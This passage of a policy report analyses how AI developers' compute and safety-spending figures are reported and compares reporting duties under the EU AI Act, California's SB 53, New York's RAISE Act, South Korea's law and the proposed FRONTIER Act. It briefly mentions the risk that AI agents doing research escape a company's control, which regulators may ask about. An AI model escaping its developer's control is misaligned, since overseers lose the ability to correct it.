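In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring used compute equal to about 20 percent of the inference compute it monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, whether for a customer or during training and tests. The Next Web pointed out that the company did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitored. If that share were a tenth, monitoring would take about 2 percent of the total, and if it were half, about 10 percent.

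This distinction is easy to miss. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported the estimate correctly but then described it as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". Even if a cluster ran only monitored inference, adding 20 units of monitoring to every 100 units of work would use 20 out of 120 units, or one sixth of the cluster.

A month later, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company had shifted between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026). This figure describes a change, and the starting share isn't public. An increase from 1 percent to 8 percent would fit Chen's statement as well as one from 10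 percent to 17 percent. It is also unclear whether the percentage refers to all of OpenAI's compute or only to the part used for training. The figure probably overlaps with the monitoring estimate, so adding the two would be a mistake.

In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. Business Today reports that Anthropic considers its estimates conservative, which fits its practice of counting work split evenly between safety and capabilities as capability work.

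News outlets disagree about what a second number in the post, 12 percent, measures. Mint and Business Today take it as the share of compute for AI-driven research that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) takes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research, which would mean it isn't a safety figure. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, combines the numbers and reports that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Scripps News does the same.

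The "safety monitoring" version looks like a misreading. Anthropic measures the oversight of its agents separately from the allocation of its compute, and the other press accounts treat these percentages as compute allocation. The "safety monitoring" version also presents them as shares of all compute rather than of research compute. The 6 percent is the only figure that every account describes as safety, and it would be a smaller share of all compute. Tom's Hardware calculated from the prospectus that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's computing costs went to purposes other than serving customers. If all of that was research and the proportion also held in July, safety research took about 4 percent of the total.

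Anthropic's prospectus doesn't appear to provide a better number, since the draft that The Indian Express described gave no amount for safety research. American accounting rules require a listed company to report its total research and development costs, but not to report safety spending separately.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge: 20% | Compute for controlling AI more intelligent than people | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years, with no timetable |
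| OpenAI's monitoring: about 20% | Compute for monitoring | The inference compute that it monitors | Estimate from August 2026 |
| Chen: 5–10% | Compute moved from training to safety work | "Computing resources", undefined | Before 30 September 2026 |
| Anthropic: about 6% | Compute for safety work | Compute for AI research and development | One week in July 2026 |

Applying all four to Larkfield shows why nobody can rank them. Suppose Larkfield uses 100 units of compute this year, including 60 for research, monitors 15 units of inference, and has doubled its compute every year since it used 12.5 units three years ago. A pledge like OpenAI's, based on those 12.5 units and spread evenly over four years, would provide about 0.6 units this year. Monitoring at OpenAI's rate would take 3 units, and safety work at Anthropic's rate would take 3.6. A shift like Chen's, if it referred to all compute,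 would add 5 to 10 units to whatever Larkfield already used.

On these assumptions, both 20 percent figures represent less compute than the 6 percent figure. If Larkfield monitored 50 units of inference instead of 15, monitoring alone would take 10 units, and the order would change again.

Epoch AI now estimates the total compute that five leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, use for research, training and inference. These estimates give a rough denominator for calculating the share of all compute used for safety, but the amount used for safety still has to come from the companies.

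### The call for one third

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed a minimum in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), which called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The revised version published in *Science* in May 2024 kept the figure.

One third of Larkfield's research budget is $3.33 billion, and the company falls short of that under every definition in the table. It would have to spend eleven times as much if only alignment and interpretability research counts, and a third more if all five items count. "Ethical use" could also include work, such as reducing bias, that none of the five items clearly covers. The proposal works as a statement of priorities, since a company at 6 percent is far below one third on almost any reading, but a regulator couldn't enforce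 it without a much more detailed definition.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable. In its example, the limit reduces capability research from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent, with 51 percent going to serving customers. A company could comply by moving compute to serving customers, so the regulator would not need to decide whether each safety project was worthwhile. But the limit would not guarantee any additional safety research.

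### Relabelling, and what a fixed definition can still show

Any minimum safety share gives companies a reason to relabel work they already do. Larkfield could raise its safety share from 15 to 25 percent by reclassifying its behaviour training. Insurers and utilities have a similar incentive under the spending rules that apply to them. A duty that only requires disclosure creates a weaker incentive, but companies would still want to look responsible compared with their rivals.

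Broad spending categories make a company's claims hard to check. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, February 2026) reported, citing ten current and former employees, that OpenAI had moved resources from long-term research to improving ChatGPT. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed this, saying that "long-term, foundational research" still took the majority of the company's compute and investment. Both accounts could be true if Chen was counting work on the language models behind ChatGPT as long-term research. Without a definition, nobody outside the company could test his claim.

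Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that companies could not get around by reframing their work. They would rather classify harmless work as capability research than miss any capability research. The equivalent rule for a safety share would be to leave out any doubtful spending. Under that rule, Larkfield would exclude its behaviour training and probably its weight security, and report at most 10.5 percent.

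Under such a rule, a developer would get no credit for safety work that also improved its product, and some of the most useful work may do both. This would be a serious drawback if the law set a minimum share, but less so if it only asked for a figure, since the developer could describe the excluded work separately. Westover and Sheffield suggest that their definition would be easier to apply without its exemption for "narrow safety activities", a sign that this boundary is hard to draw.

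Better records would help enforce a definition. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log the chip-hours of every workload, along with details such as its type, its user and the model involved. They argue that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to deceive. That would be accurate enough to show whether capability research had fallen from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent. But if they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error could be as large as Anthropic's entire safety figure.

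Reported safety spending can still reveal a trend if a company exaggerates by the same proportion each year. Suppose Larkfield's true safety share falls from 4 percent to 2 percent, and the company overstates it by half each year. It reports 6 percent and then 3 percent, so the reported share also halves. To hide the fall, it would have to report 6 percent again, three times the true share. An auditor could look for that change by checking whether the company had classified the same kinds of work differently from one year to the next, which is easier than deciding what counts as safety.

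The other part of the objection, that a share measures effort rather than results, is harder to answer. If Larkfield invented a monitor that caught as much at half the cost, its broadest safety share would fall from 25 to 22 percent, and a reader might mistake the improvement for neglect. A fixed definition can't prevent this, so the company would have to explain the change, ideally with evidence of what the new monitor catches.

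A promise about inputs, by contrast, is kept if the company provides what it said it would. Suppose OpenAI had promised to allocate to the Superalignment team, each year, at least 5 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023. It already set compute budgets each quarter, so it should have had the records to report the team's allocation. Three quarterly reports could have shown by the spring of 2024 that the team's allocation was falling behind. Instead, the public learned of the shortfall from departing and anonymous staff after OpenAI had disbanded the team.

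## What AI laws and bills require developers to report

OpenAI did not have to give anyone quarterly reports on its Superalignment team, because its pledge was voluntary. Governments have since begun to require reports from frontier developers by law. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea all use training compute to decide which developers must report. Only the EU clearly requires developers to report a figure for their compute, and none of the four requires one for safety spending.

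### The American order of 2023

The United States came closest to collecting compute figures routinely. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from two groups.

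One group was companies training, or intending to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how they protected them, and how the models performed in safety tests. The other group was anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report its location and computing power.

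Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted as large if its machines shared a data centre and a fast network and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. That is equivalent to 100,000 of Larkfield's chips, which at 40 percent utilisation would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Officials could therefore have compared what a company was able to train with what it reported training. They could not have seen how the company divided the rest of its computing power, and the order did not cover safety spending.

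In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made this a regular duty. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. For seven quarters after a report, the company would also have to confirm when it had nothing new to report. Without that confirmation, the bureau couldn't tell whether a silent company had done nothing or ignored the rule. The bureau expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies.

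Under the Defense Production Act, a person who wilfully fails to provide required information risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is tiny for a large AI developer, but the prison term would worry the people responsible for the report.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule. Its successors are voluntary. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump signed an order that month asking developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". In September, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with him. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's main measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess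 safety, as voluntary.

Congress has not filled the gap. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected federal bills, showed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding the EU threshold or learning that it will. The notification must include information showing that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means an estimate of its training compute.

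Larkfield's pre-training run of 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 21 days on its cluster, so it would pass 10^25 on the third day. Larkfield would know this when it planned the run, so the two weeks it has to notify the Commission would probably start before training did. The Commission would then learn about the model long before customers could use it.

Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep. It includes the computing resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Most developers must keep this documentation even for models well below 10^25 FLOP, although the Act exempts many open-source models under that threshold.

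The energy figure is a weak check on the compute figure, because a developer that doesn't know its energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources it used. If Larkfield understated its compute by half and calculated its energy use from that number, the two figures would agree even though both were wrong.

Developers send this documentation to the EU's AI Office only when the office requests it, and the Act protects any trade secrets it contains. Each set of documentation describes one model. An official who wanted to know Larkfield's research compute for a year would have to request the documentation for every model, and would still miss failed runs and experiments that never became a product.

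Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. Breaches include ignoring a request for information or answering it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for giving a false compute figure. The Commission's power to impose these fines began in August 2026.

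The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closest to imposing a safety-spending duty. Under Measure 8.2, signatories commit to giving appropriate staff, money, information and compute to the people responsible for managing a model's most serious risks. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter.

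The Code makes a similar commitment for model testing teams. According to Kodama and Chen, these teams should have adequate compute, staff and engineering support, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access to a model before release. Outside evaluators should get comparable resources.

None of this requires a developer to publish or submit an amount, and "appropriate" sets no minimum. Larkfield could give its risk managers 1 percent of its research compute and argue that they needed no more, and an official would have no threshold to compare it with. The measure does give the Commission grounds to ask about these resources, and the Act lets it request any further information it needs to assess compliance. It could therefore plausibly demand the risk managers' budget from a developer that relies on the Code.

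A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, still has to comply with the Act. Kodama and Chen quote guidelines under which such a company is expected to explain how its own measures meet the legal requirements, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information. A non-signatory could therefore have to explain its safety resources in more detail than a company that had promised to provide them.

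### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its reporting duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. Such an assessment could cover the risk that AI agents doing research escape the company's control. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

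The summaries are due every three months, but the statute also allows "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer", which the developer has to tell the office about in writing. The wording doesn't require the office to agree, so Larkfield could announce that it would report every six months, and the office would have to argue that this was unreasonable.

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, doesn't report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The penalty for breaking a framework gives a developer's promises some legal force. If Larkfield's framework committed it to spending 5 percent of its research compute on safety, falling short could be a violation. But SB 53 doesn't require a framework to include such a number,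 and the possibility of a fine gives developers a reason to leave it out.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the two laws require identical frameworks and use the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. New York also requires summaries of internal risk assessments every three months. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours.

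Before it was amended, New York's bill defined a large developer by its compute spending, with a threshold of $100 million spent on training frontier models. To apply that test, someone would have had to work out the cost of each training run, including any shared equipment. The amendment used revenue instead, which is much easier to establish because companies already record it in their accounts. But the change also removed a reason for developers to calculate the cost of their compute and for officials to ask about it.

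The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster.

New York, unlike California, also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. N.Y. General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* section requires the statement to give the company's names and addresses, its main owners, and three people whom officials can contact. For a private company, the owners include anyone with a stake of 5 percent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands. The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected.

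This statement would give officials a contact for questions about Larkfield's compute, but not the amount of compute Larkfield has. The same section requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and Morrison Foerster notes that the office may add reporting or publication requirements that further safety and transparency. New York could therefore try to require compute or safety-spending figures without passing another law. A developer might object that the legislature listed the statement's contents and included neither figure, so the broader power to add reporting requirements is probably a safer legal basis than the statement provision.

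The office may need some figures from developers in any case. Large developers have to pay its running costs in "pro rata shares", but the section doesn't specify what the shares are based on. If the office based them on compute or research spending, it would have to collect that figure from every company on its list.

Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, grouped it with California's and New York's laws and said that a proposed federal law would move the subject of all three to the federal level.

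### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. A government decree sets the compute threshold for its safety duties at 10^26 operations. A company above that threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, but the Act doesn't require it to include the cost of this work. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative, whose tasks include submitting these results.

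If a company submitted nothing, the ministry would have to investigate and order it to comply before imposing a fine. If the company ignored the order, the ministry could fine it up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The same maximum applies to a foreign company that should have appointed a representative but didn't.

The table compares these laws with the revoked American order.

| Law | Who must report | Main reports and recipient | How often | Maximum penalty |
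|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers above 10^26 operations; holders of large clusters | Training plans, test results and cluster capacity, to the Commerce Department | Quarterly, under the proposed rule | $10,000 and a year in prison |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | Notification and, on request, documentation with compute and energy, to the Commission and its AI Office | Once per model, with documentation kept up to date | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
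| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500m in revenue | Risk summaries and incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | Summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Risk summaries, incidents and a disclosure statement, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Summaries every three months; statement every two years | $1m, then $3m; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
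| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers above 10^26 operations | Results of risk management, to the Minister of Science and ICT | Not fixed in the Act | 30m won, after ignoring an order |

An outsider can still infer a little from the American thresholds. If Larkfield publishes a framework under SB 53, it has presumably used more than 10^26 operations to train at least one model. But an outsider could not tell from the framework whether Larkfield had used just over that amount or a hundred times as much, or whether the amount had changed from one year to the next.

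### The FRONTIER Act

One bill in Congress would use spending, as well as compute, to decide who has to report. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Trahan first released a 269-page discussion draft on AI in June 2026. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the draft defined a large frontier developer by revenue above $500 million, as the state laws do. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the House committee responsible for its subject.

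The part on frontier developers became the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that it was introduced on 23 July as a stand-alone bill proposing audits and transparency reports. It would create three groups of developers, and each group after the first would also have to file the reports required of the group before it.

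| Group | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also revenue above $50m and at least $1bn in AI-related development expenditures over 36 months | Publish a risk framework; commission a yearly audit; send a risk summary every three months; file a yearly disclosure statement |
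| Very large frontier developer | Also revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn in AI-related development expenditures over 36 months | Undergo an independent assessment at least every six months |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would be in charge and would receive the incident reports, risk summaries and assessments. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review each incident report and risk summary. This clause reduces the risk that a report goes unread, but it doesn't require the Under Secretary to act on what the report contains. California's SB 53 likewise requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports.

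#### What the spending thresholds count

The bill defines "AI-related development expenditures" as amounts attributable to AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". A developer's total would therefore combine spending on making a model more capable with spending on testing it for danger and protecting its weights.

Four of the five kinds of spending that Larkfield might classify as safety would therefore count toward the threshold. Alignment research is part of development, dangerous-capability tests are evaluation, weight protection is security, and behaviour training is training or fine-tuning. Monitoring customers' use is less certain, because it happens after development. With a research budget of $10 billion a year, Larkfield would spend about $30 billion over 36 months, three times the threshold for the top group, whether or not it counted monitoring.

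The definition matters more for a smaller company. Suppose that over 36 months a company spends $960 million on training models and $50 million on testing and securing them. The $50 million brings its total to $1.01 billion and makes it a large frontier developer. A second company could reach the same total by spending $510 million on training and $500 million on safety. The Under Secretary would treat the two companies identically and would have no routine way to tell them apart.

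Combining the categories is reasonable for a threshold, because the company doesn't have to decide which work counts as safety and can't avoid the threshold by relabelling training as testing. The definition also counts amounts "paid or incurred" regardless of how the company spreads them over its accounts. This avoids the problem in Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's research spending, where the total depended on how many years the equipment was assumed to last. A company that uses the same chips for research and for serving customers would still have to divide their cost between the two, and the bill doesn't specify how.

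The revenue test can exempt a company from some duties even if it spends heavily on training. A company that spent $3 billion on training but earned only $40 million over 36 months would not be a large frontier developer. It would have to provide a report with each new model and report incidents, but would not need a framework, audit or disclosure statement. This could apply to a research company that trains very capable models but hasn't yet released a product.

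The bill sets these spending thresholds but doesn't require developers to report their spending. On the first day of every month, each developer checks for itself whether it has crossed a threshold in the previous 36 months. A company near the threshold would need a running total of its development spending, including security and evaluation. Those records could supply much of the data for a safety-spending report, but a company far above the threshold might not have them, since it could skip the detailed calculation.

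The Under Secretary would need similar figures because the bill requires a review of the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account changes in the cost of developing and training models. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If officials relied on press estimates and raised the top threshold too far, they would exempt companies from independent assessment, and only Congress could reverse that.

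#### What the reports contain

The disclosure statement closely follows New York's. It covers the company's identity, offices, main owners and contacts, but not how the company spends its money. A large developer would file it every year and pay a fee, and the Under Secretary would publish a list of those that had filed. The public would then know that each company on the list had spent at least $1 billion over 36 months, but not the exact amount.

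The report developers would publish with each new model wouldn't include compute either. It would cover the model's release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, among other things. A developer could black out trade secrets or details that might endanger security, but would have to explain why and send the Under Secretary the full version. Knowingly giving a false impression in the report would be a violation, unless the developer made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

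The independent assessments are the most likely way to learn what resources developers devote to safety. Assessors would have to be licensed by the government and independent of the AI industry. A developer would have to give them timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed. An assessor judging whether Larkfield's risk monitoring was adequate might well ask how many people and chips Larkfield had assigned to it, and could recommend more.

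After each assessment, Larkfield would have 14 days to tell the assessor what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The assessor would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, Larkfield would have to send the Under Secretary a report that included the opinion. The lead assessor, rather than an officer of Larkfield, would sign a statement that the assessment was accurate and left out nothing material.

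Larkfield's report would also have to contain "such additional information as the Under Secretary may require by regulation". Those words seem broad enough to cover a yearly figure for research compute and the part of it used for safety. If so, an Under Secretary could require both figures from the very large developers without new legislation from Congress, though a later Under Secretary could drop the requirement just as easily.

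Developers would not need assessments until the government had licensed assessors. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, but the duty on developers would begin no sooner than a year after the first licence went to an assessor able to take on a client. If the office issued that licence two years late, developers could legally go without assessments for two more years.

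#### Penalties and state laws

The bill allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so Larkfield could owe up to $90 million for sending a quarterly risk summary 90 days late. Under SB 53, the maximum would be $1 million if the late summary counted as one violation. A missing disclosure statement would cost much less than a missing summary, at $10,000 a day, or $900,000 for 90 days. The same delay in filing New York's statement would cost $90,000, plus any contribution the company owed toward the office's costs.

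The federal Attorney General could sue for these penalties, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports. A state's case would pause if the federal government sued over the same violation. The largest penalty, up to $10 million a day, would be for disobeying an emergency order to stop or restrict a dangerous model. People who wilfully disobeyed such an order could also face prison.

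In exchange, states would lose much of their power over the subject. The bill would stop them from adopting or enforcing requirements for developers to disclose how they reduce catastrophic risks, or to disclose information about a model's training that relates to those risks. The ban would probably cover state laws on training compute, as well as laws requiring a safety share, since the share describes part of how a company reduces risk. If so, Congress would be preventing states from collecting these figures without collecting them itself.

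A state might avoid the ban by requiring compute figures for another purpose, such as planning its electricity supply. Developers would probably challenge such a law if it applied only to them. Saxena reports that the June draft limited its ban on state rules to three years unless Congress renewed it. The ban in the House of Representatives bill has no end date.

#### Where the bill stands

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", told an industry conference that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the 11 bills might be combined again for a vote in December.

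By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and would require more reporting of safety incidents. Developers would also have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build new models largely without people, and let auditors examine it.

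These changes would make a compute report more likely. States could again try to require figures that Congress had left out. Depending on its wording, a disclosure about AI systems that build new models might also include how much compute those systems use, which is close to what Anthropic measured voluntarily in July.

### Other bills and proposals

A separate Senate bill, the AUDIT AI Act, would require more disclosure about how companies pay for compute. Two senators from each party introduced it on 19 November 2026. According to *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* (Faisal, 2026), it would give the Securities and Exchange Commission 180 days to write disclosure rules for public companies that invest in AI.

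The main requirement described in IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026) would make public companies outside the financial sector identify, in their annual and quarterly reports, the entities and arrangements they use to finance AI infrastructure. For example, a company might set up a joint venture that borrows money for a data centre, then rent the data centre from the venture, and the debt may not appear as the company's own. The regulator could also require details such as ownership stakes, debt levels and major counterparties.

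If Larkfield sold shares to the public and had guaranteed a joint venture's $8 billion loan for a data centre, the rules would probably make the guarantee public. Readers could use it to estimate how much computing capacity Larkfield would soon have, but they would not learn whether Larkfield intended to use that capacity for customers, training or safety. Mark Warner, one of the bill's sponsors, said that investors and policymakers "deserve to know where that money is going", but the bill is meant to protect investors from financial risk. A privately held developer would not have to report anything under the rules for public companies.

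In June, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal had approached the same problem from the lenders' side with the AI Bubble Transparency Act. The bill, announced in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026), would direct the Office of Financial Research to collect data from financial companies on their exposure to AI. If both bills passed, officials could compare what a developer reported about its loans with what its lenders reported. They could not check safety spending this way, because no lender or supplier keeps a matching record of it.

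Another bill would create a public registry of frontier models. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains that a developer would have to register a model with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) before putting it on the market, and give the National Security Agency access for testing. A developer that refused access would have seven days to comply. After that, it could be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available without the guidance that testing produces. Unlike most penalties described here, this fine has a minimum rather than a maximum. The registry would give officials a list of the companies that owe reports.

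In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a proposal that comes closer to addressing how developers divide their compute. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. To say how much of its research AI carries out, a company would probably have to measure all of its research, whether by compute, staff time or number of tasks. That would provide the total needed to calculate the share that goes to safety. It remains a proposal, though Trahan's reported changes to the FRONTIER Act are similar.

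Anthropic has also called for binding rules. Lau and colleagues report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to Trump's June order by proposing mandatory third-party testing. Such testing would show what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, but would not by itself show how much the company had spent on those safeguards.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. They are likely to begin with investigations, which don't need the president's signature. According to Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. A committee with subpoena power could also demand compute or safety-spending records from a particular company. This might produce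 better figures than any current law does, but only when a committee requested them.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to follow a risk-based framework. The leading proposals still contain little about compute or safety spending. According to Legal 500, Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has called for enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. Auditors could examine safety spending under such a law, but the summary of her framework doesn't mention that spending.

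Any of this will be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 56. Trump, whose administration has opposed binding safety mandates, can veto whatever passes. Legal 500 expects state laws to remain the main source of requirements and considers a federal ban on such laws much less likely than before the election.

The FRONTIER Act and the AUDIT AI Act will lapse if they have not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the office that runs it will be able to decide which other figures developers have to report.

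## How far the AI reporting laws have been enforced

By early December 2026, no frontier developer was publicly known to have paid a penalty under any of the AI reporting laws. Some duties had not yet taken effect. Others had applied for months, but officials either had taken no visible action or were still asking questions.

| Law | Stage reached by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Ended. Trump revoked it before the reporting rule was final |
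| EU AI Act | Enforced without penalty. The Commission has demanded information from developers |
| California's SB 53 | Due since January 2026, with no known penalty |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Due since January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet due. Duties begin on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not yet due. Duties begin in 2027 |

The American order produced some reports. In January 2024 the Biden administration announced that it was using the Defense Production Act to make developers report, particularly on their safety tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security also ran a pilot survey before proposing its quarterly rule that September. The government didn't publish the answers, so outsiders can't tell who replied or how fully. There is also no public record of a penalty.

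### The EU's first requests

The EU's duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes supervision during the year in between as very cooperative. His firm represents AI developers in the EU, so he saw it from their side.

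The first formal requests for information went out within weeks. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than thirty companies had received requests, but it didn't name them.

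Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than thirty companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the thirty-odd companies to questions about safety and security. If Mondaq is right, it is unknown how many companies had to answer the safety questions, and there may have been far fewer than thirty.

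The second set of requests is the clearest example so far of a regulator pursuing missing reports from AI developers. The summaries are public, so officials could see who hadn't published one. They were lenient, and apparently sent no request to a company that had published nothing but was talking to the office. That may be a sensible use of a small staff, but other companies could conclude that they can delay publishing by talking to the office.

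The August requests were probably binding, though their title, "Simple request for information", leaves some doubt. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but explains that a company may ignore a simple request about certain AI systems and risks a fine only if it gives a false or misleading reply. The August requests went to developers of models. Requests about models have a separate legal basis, and the Act allows fines for ignoring them.

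Some of the answers may have involved compute. According to Mätzler, the office expected developers to have checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk and to have prepared their technical documentation. Developers need an estimate of training compute to do the check, and the documentation must include one. It isn't public whether the office asked any developer for that figure.

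On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the AI Act "is fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall over particular incidents. A month later officials were still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48, which notes that a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. Formal investigations would come next, if the Commission decides to open any. "Fully enforced" therefore describes the Commission's powers accurately but somewhat overstates how far it had used them.

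The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel. These could matter more for safety spending than for training data, because few outsiders can tell when a safety team isn't getting its compute, as happened with OpenAI's Superalignment team.

### California's framework rule

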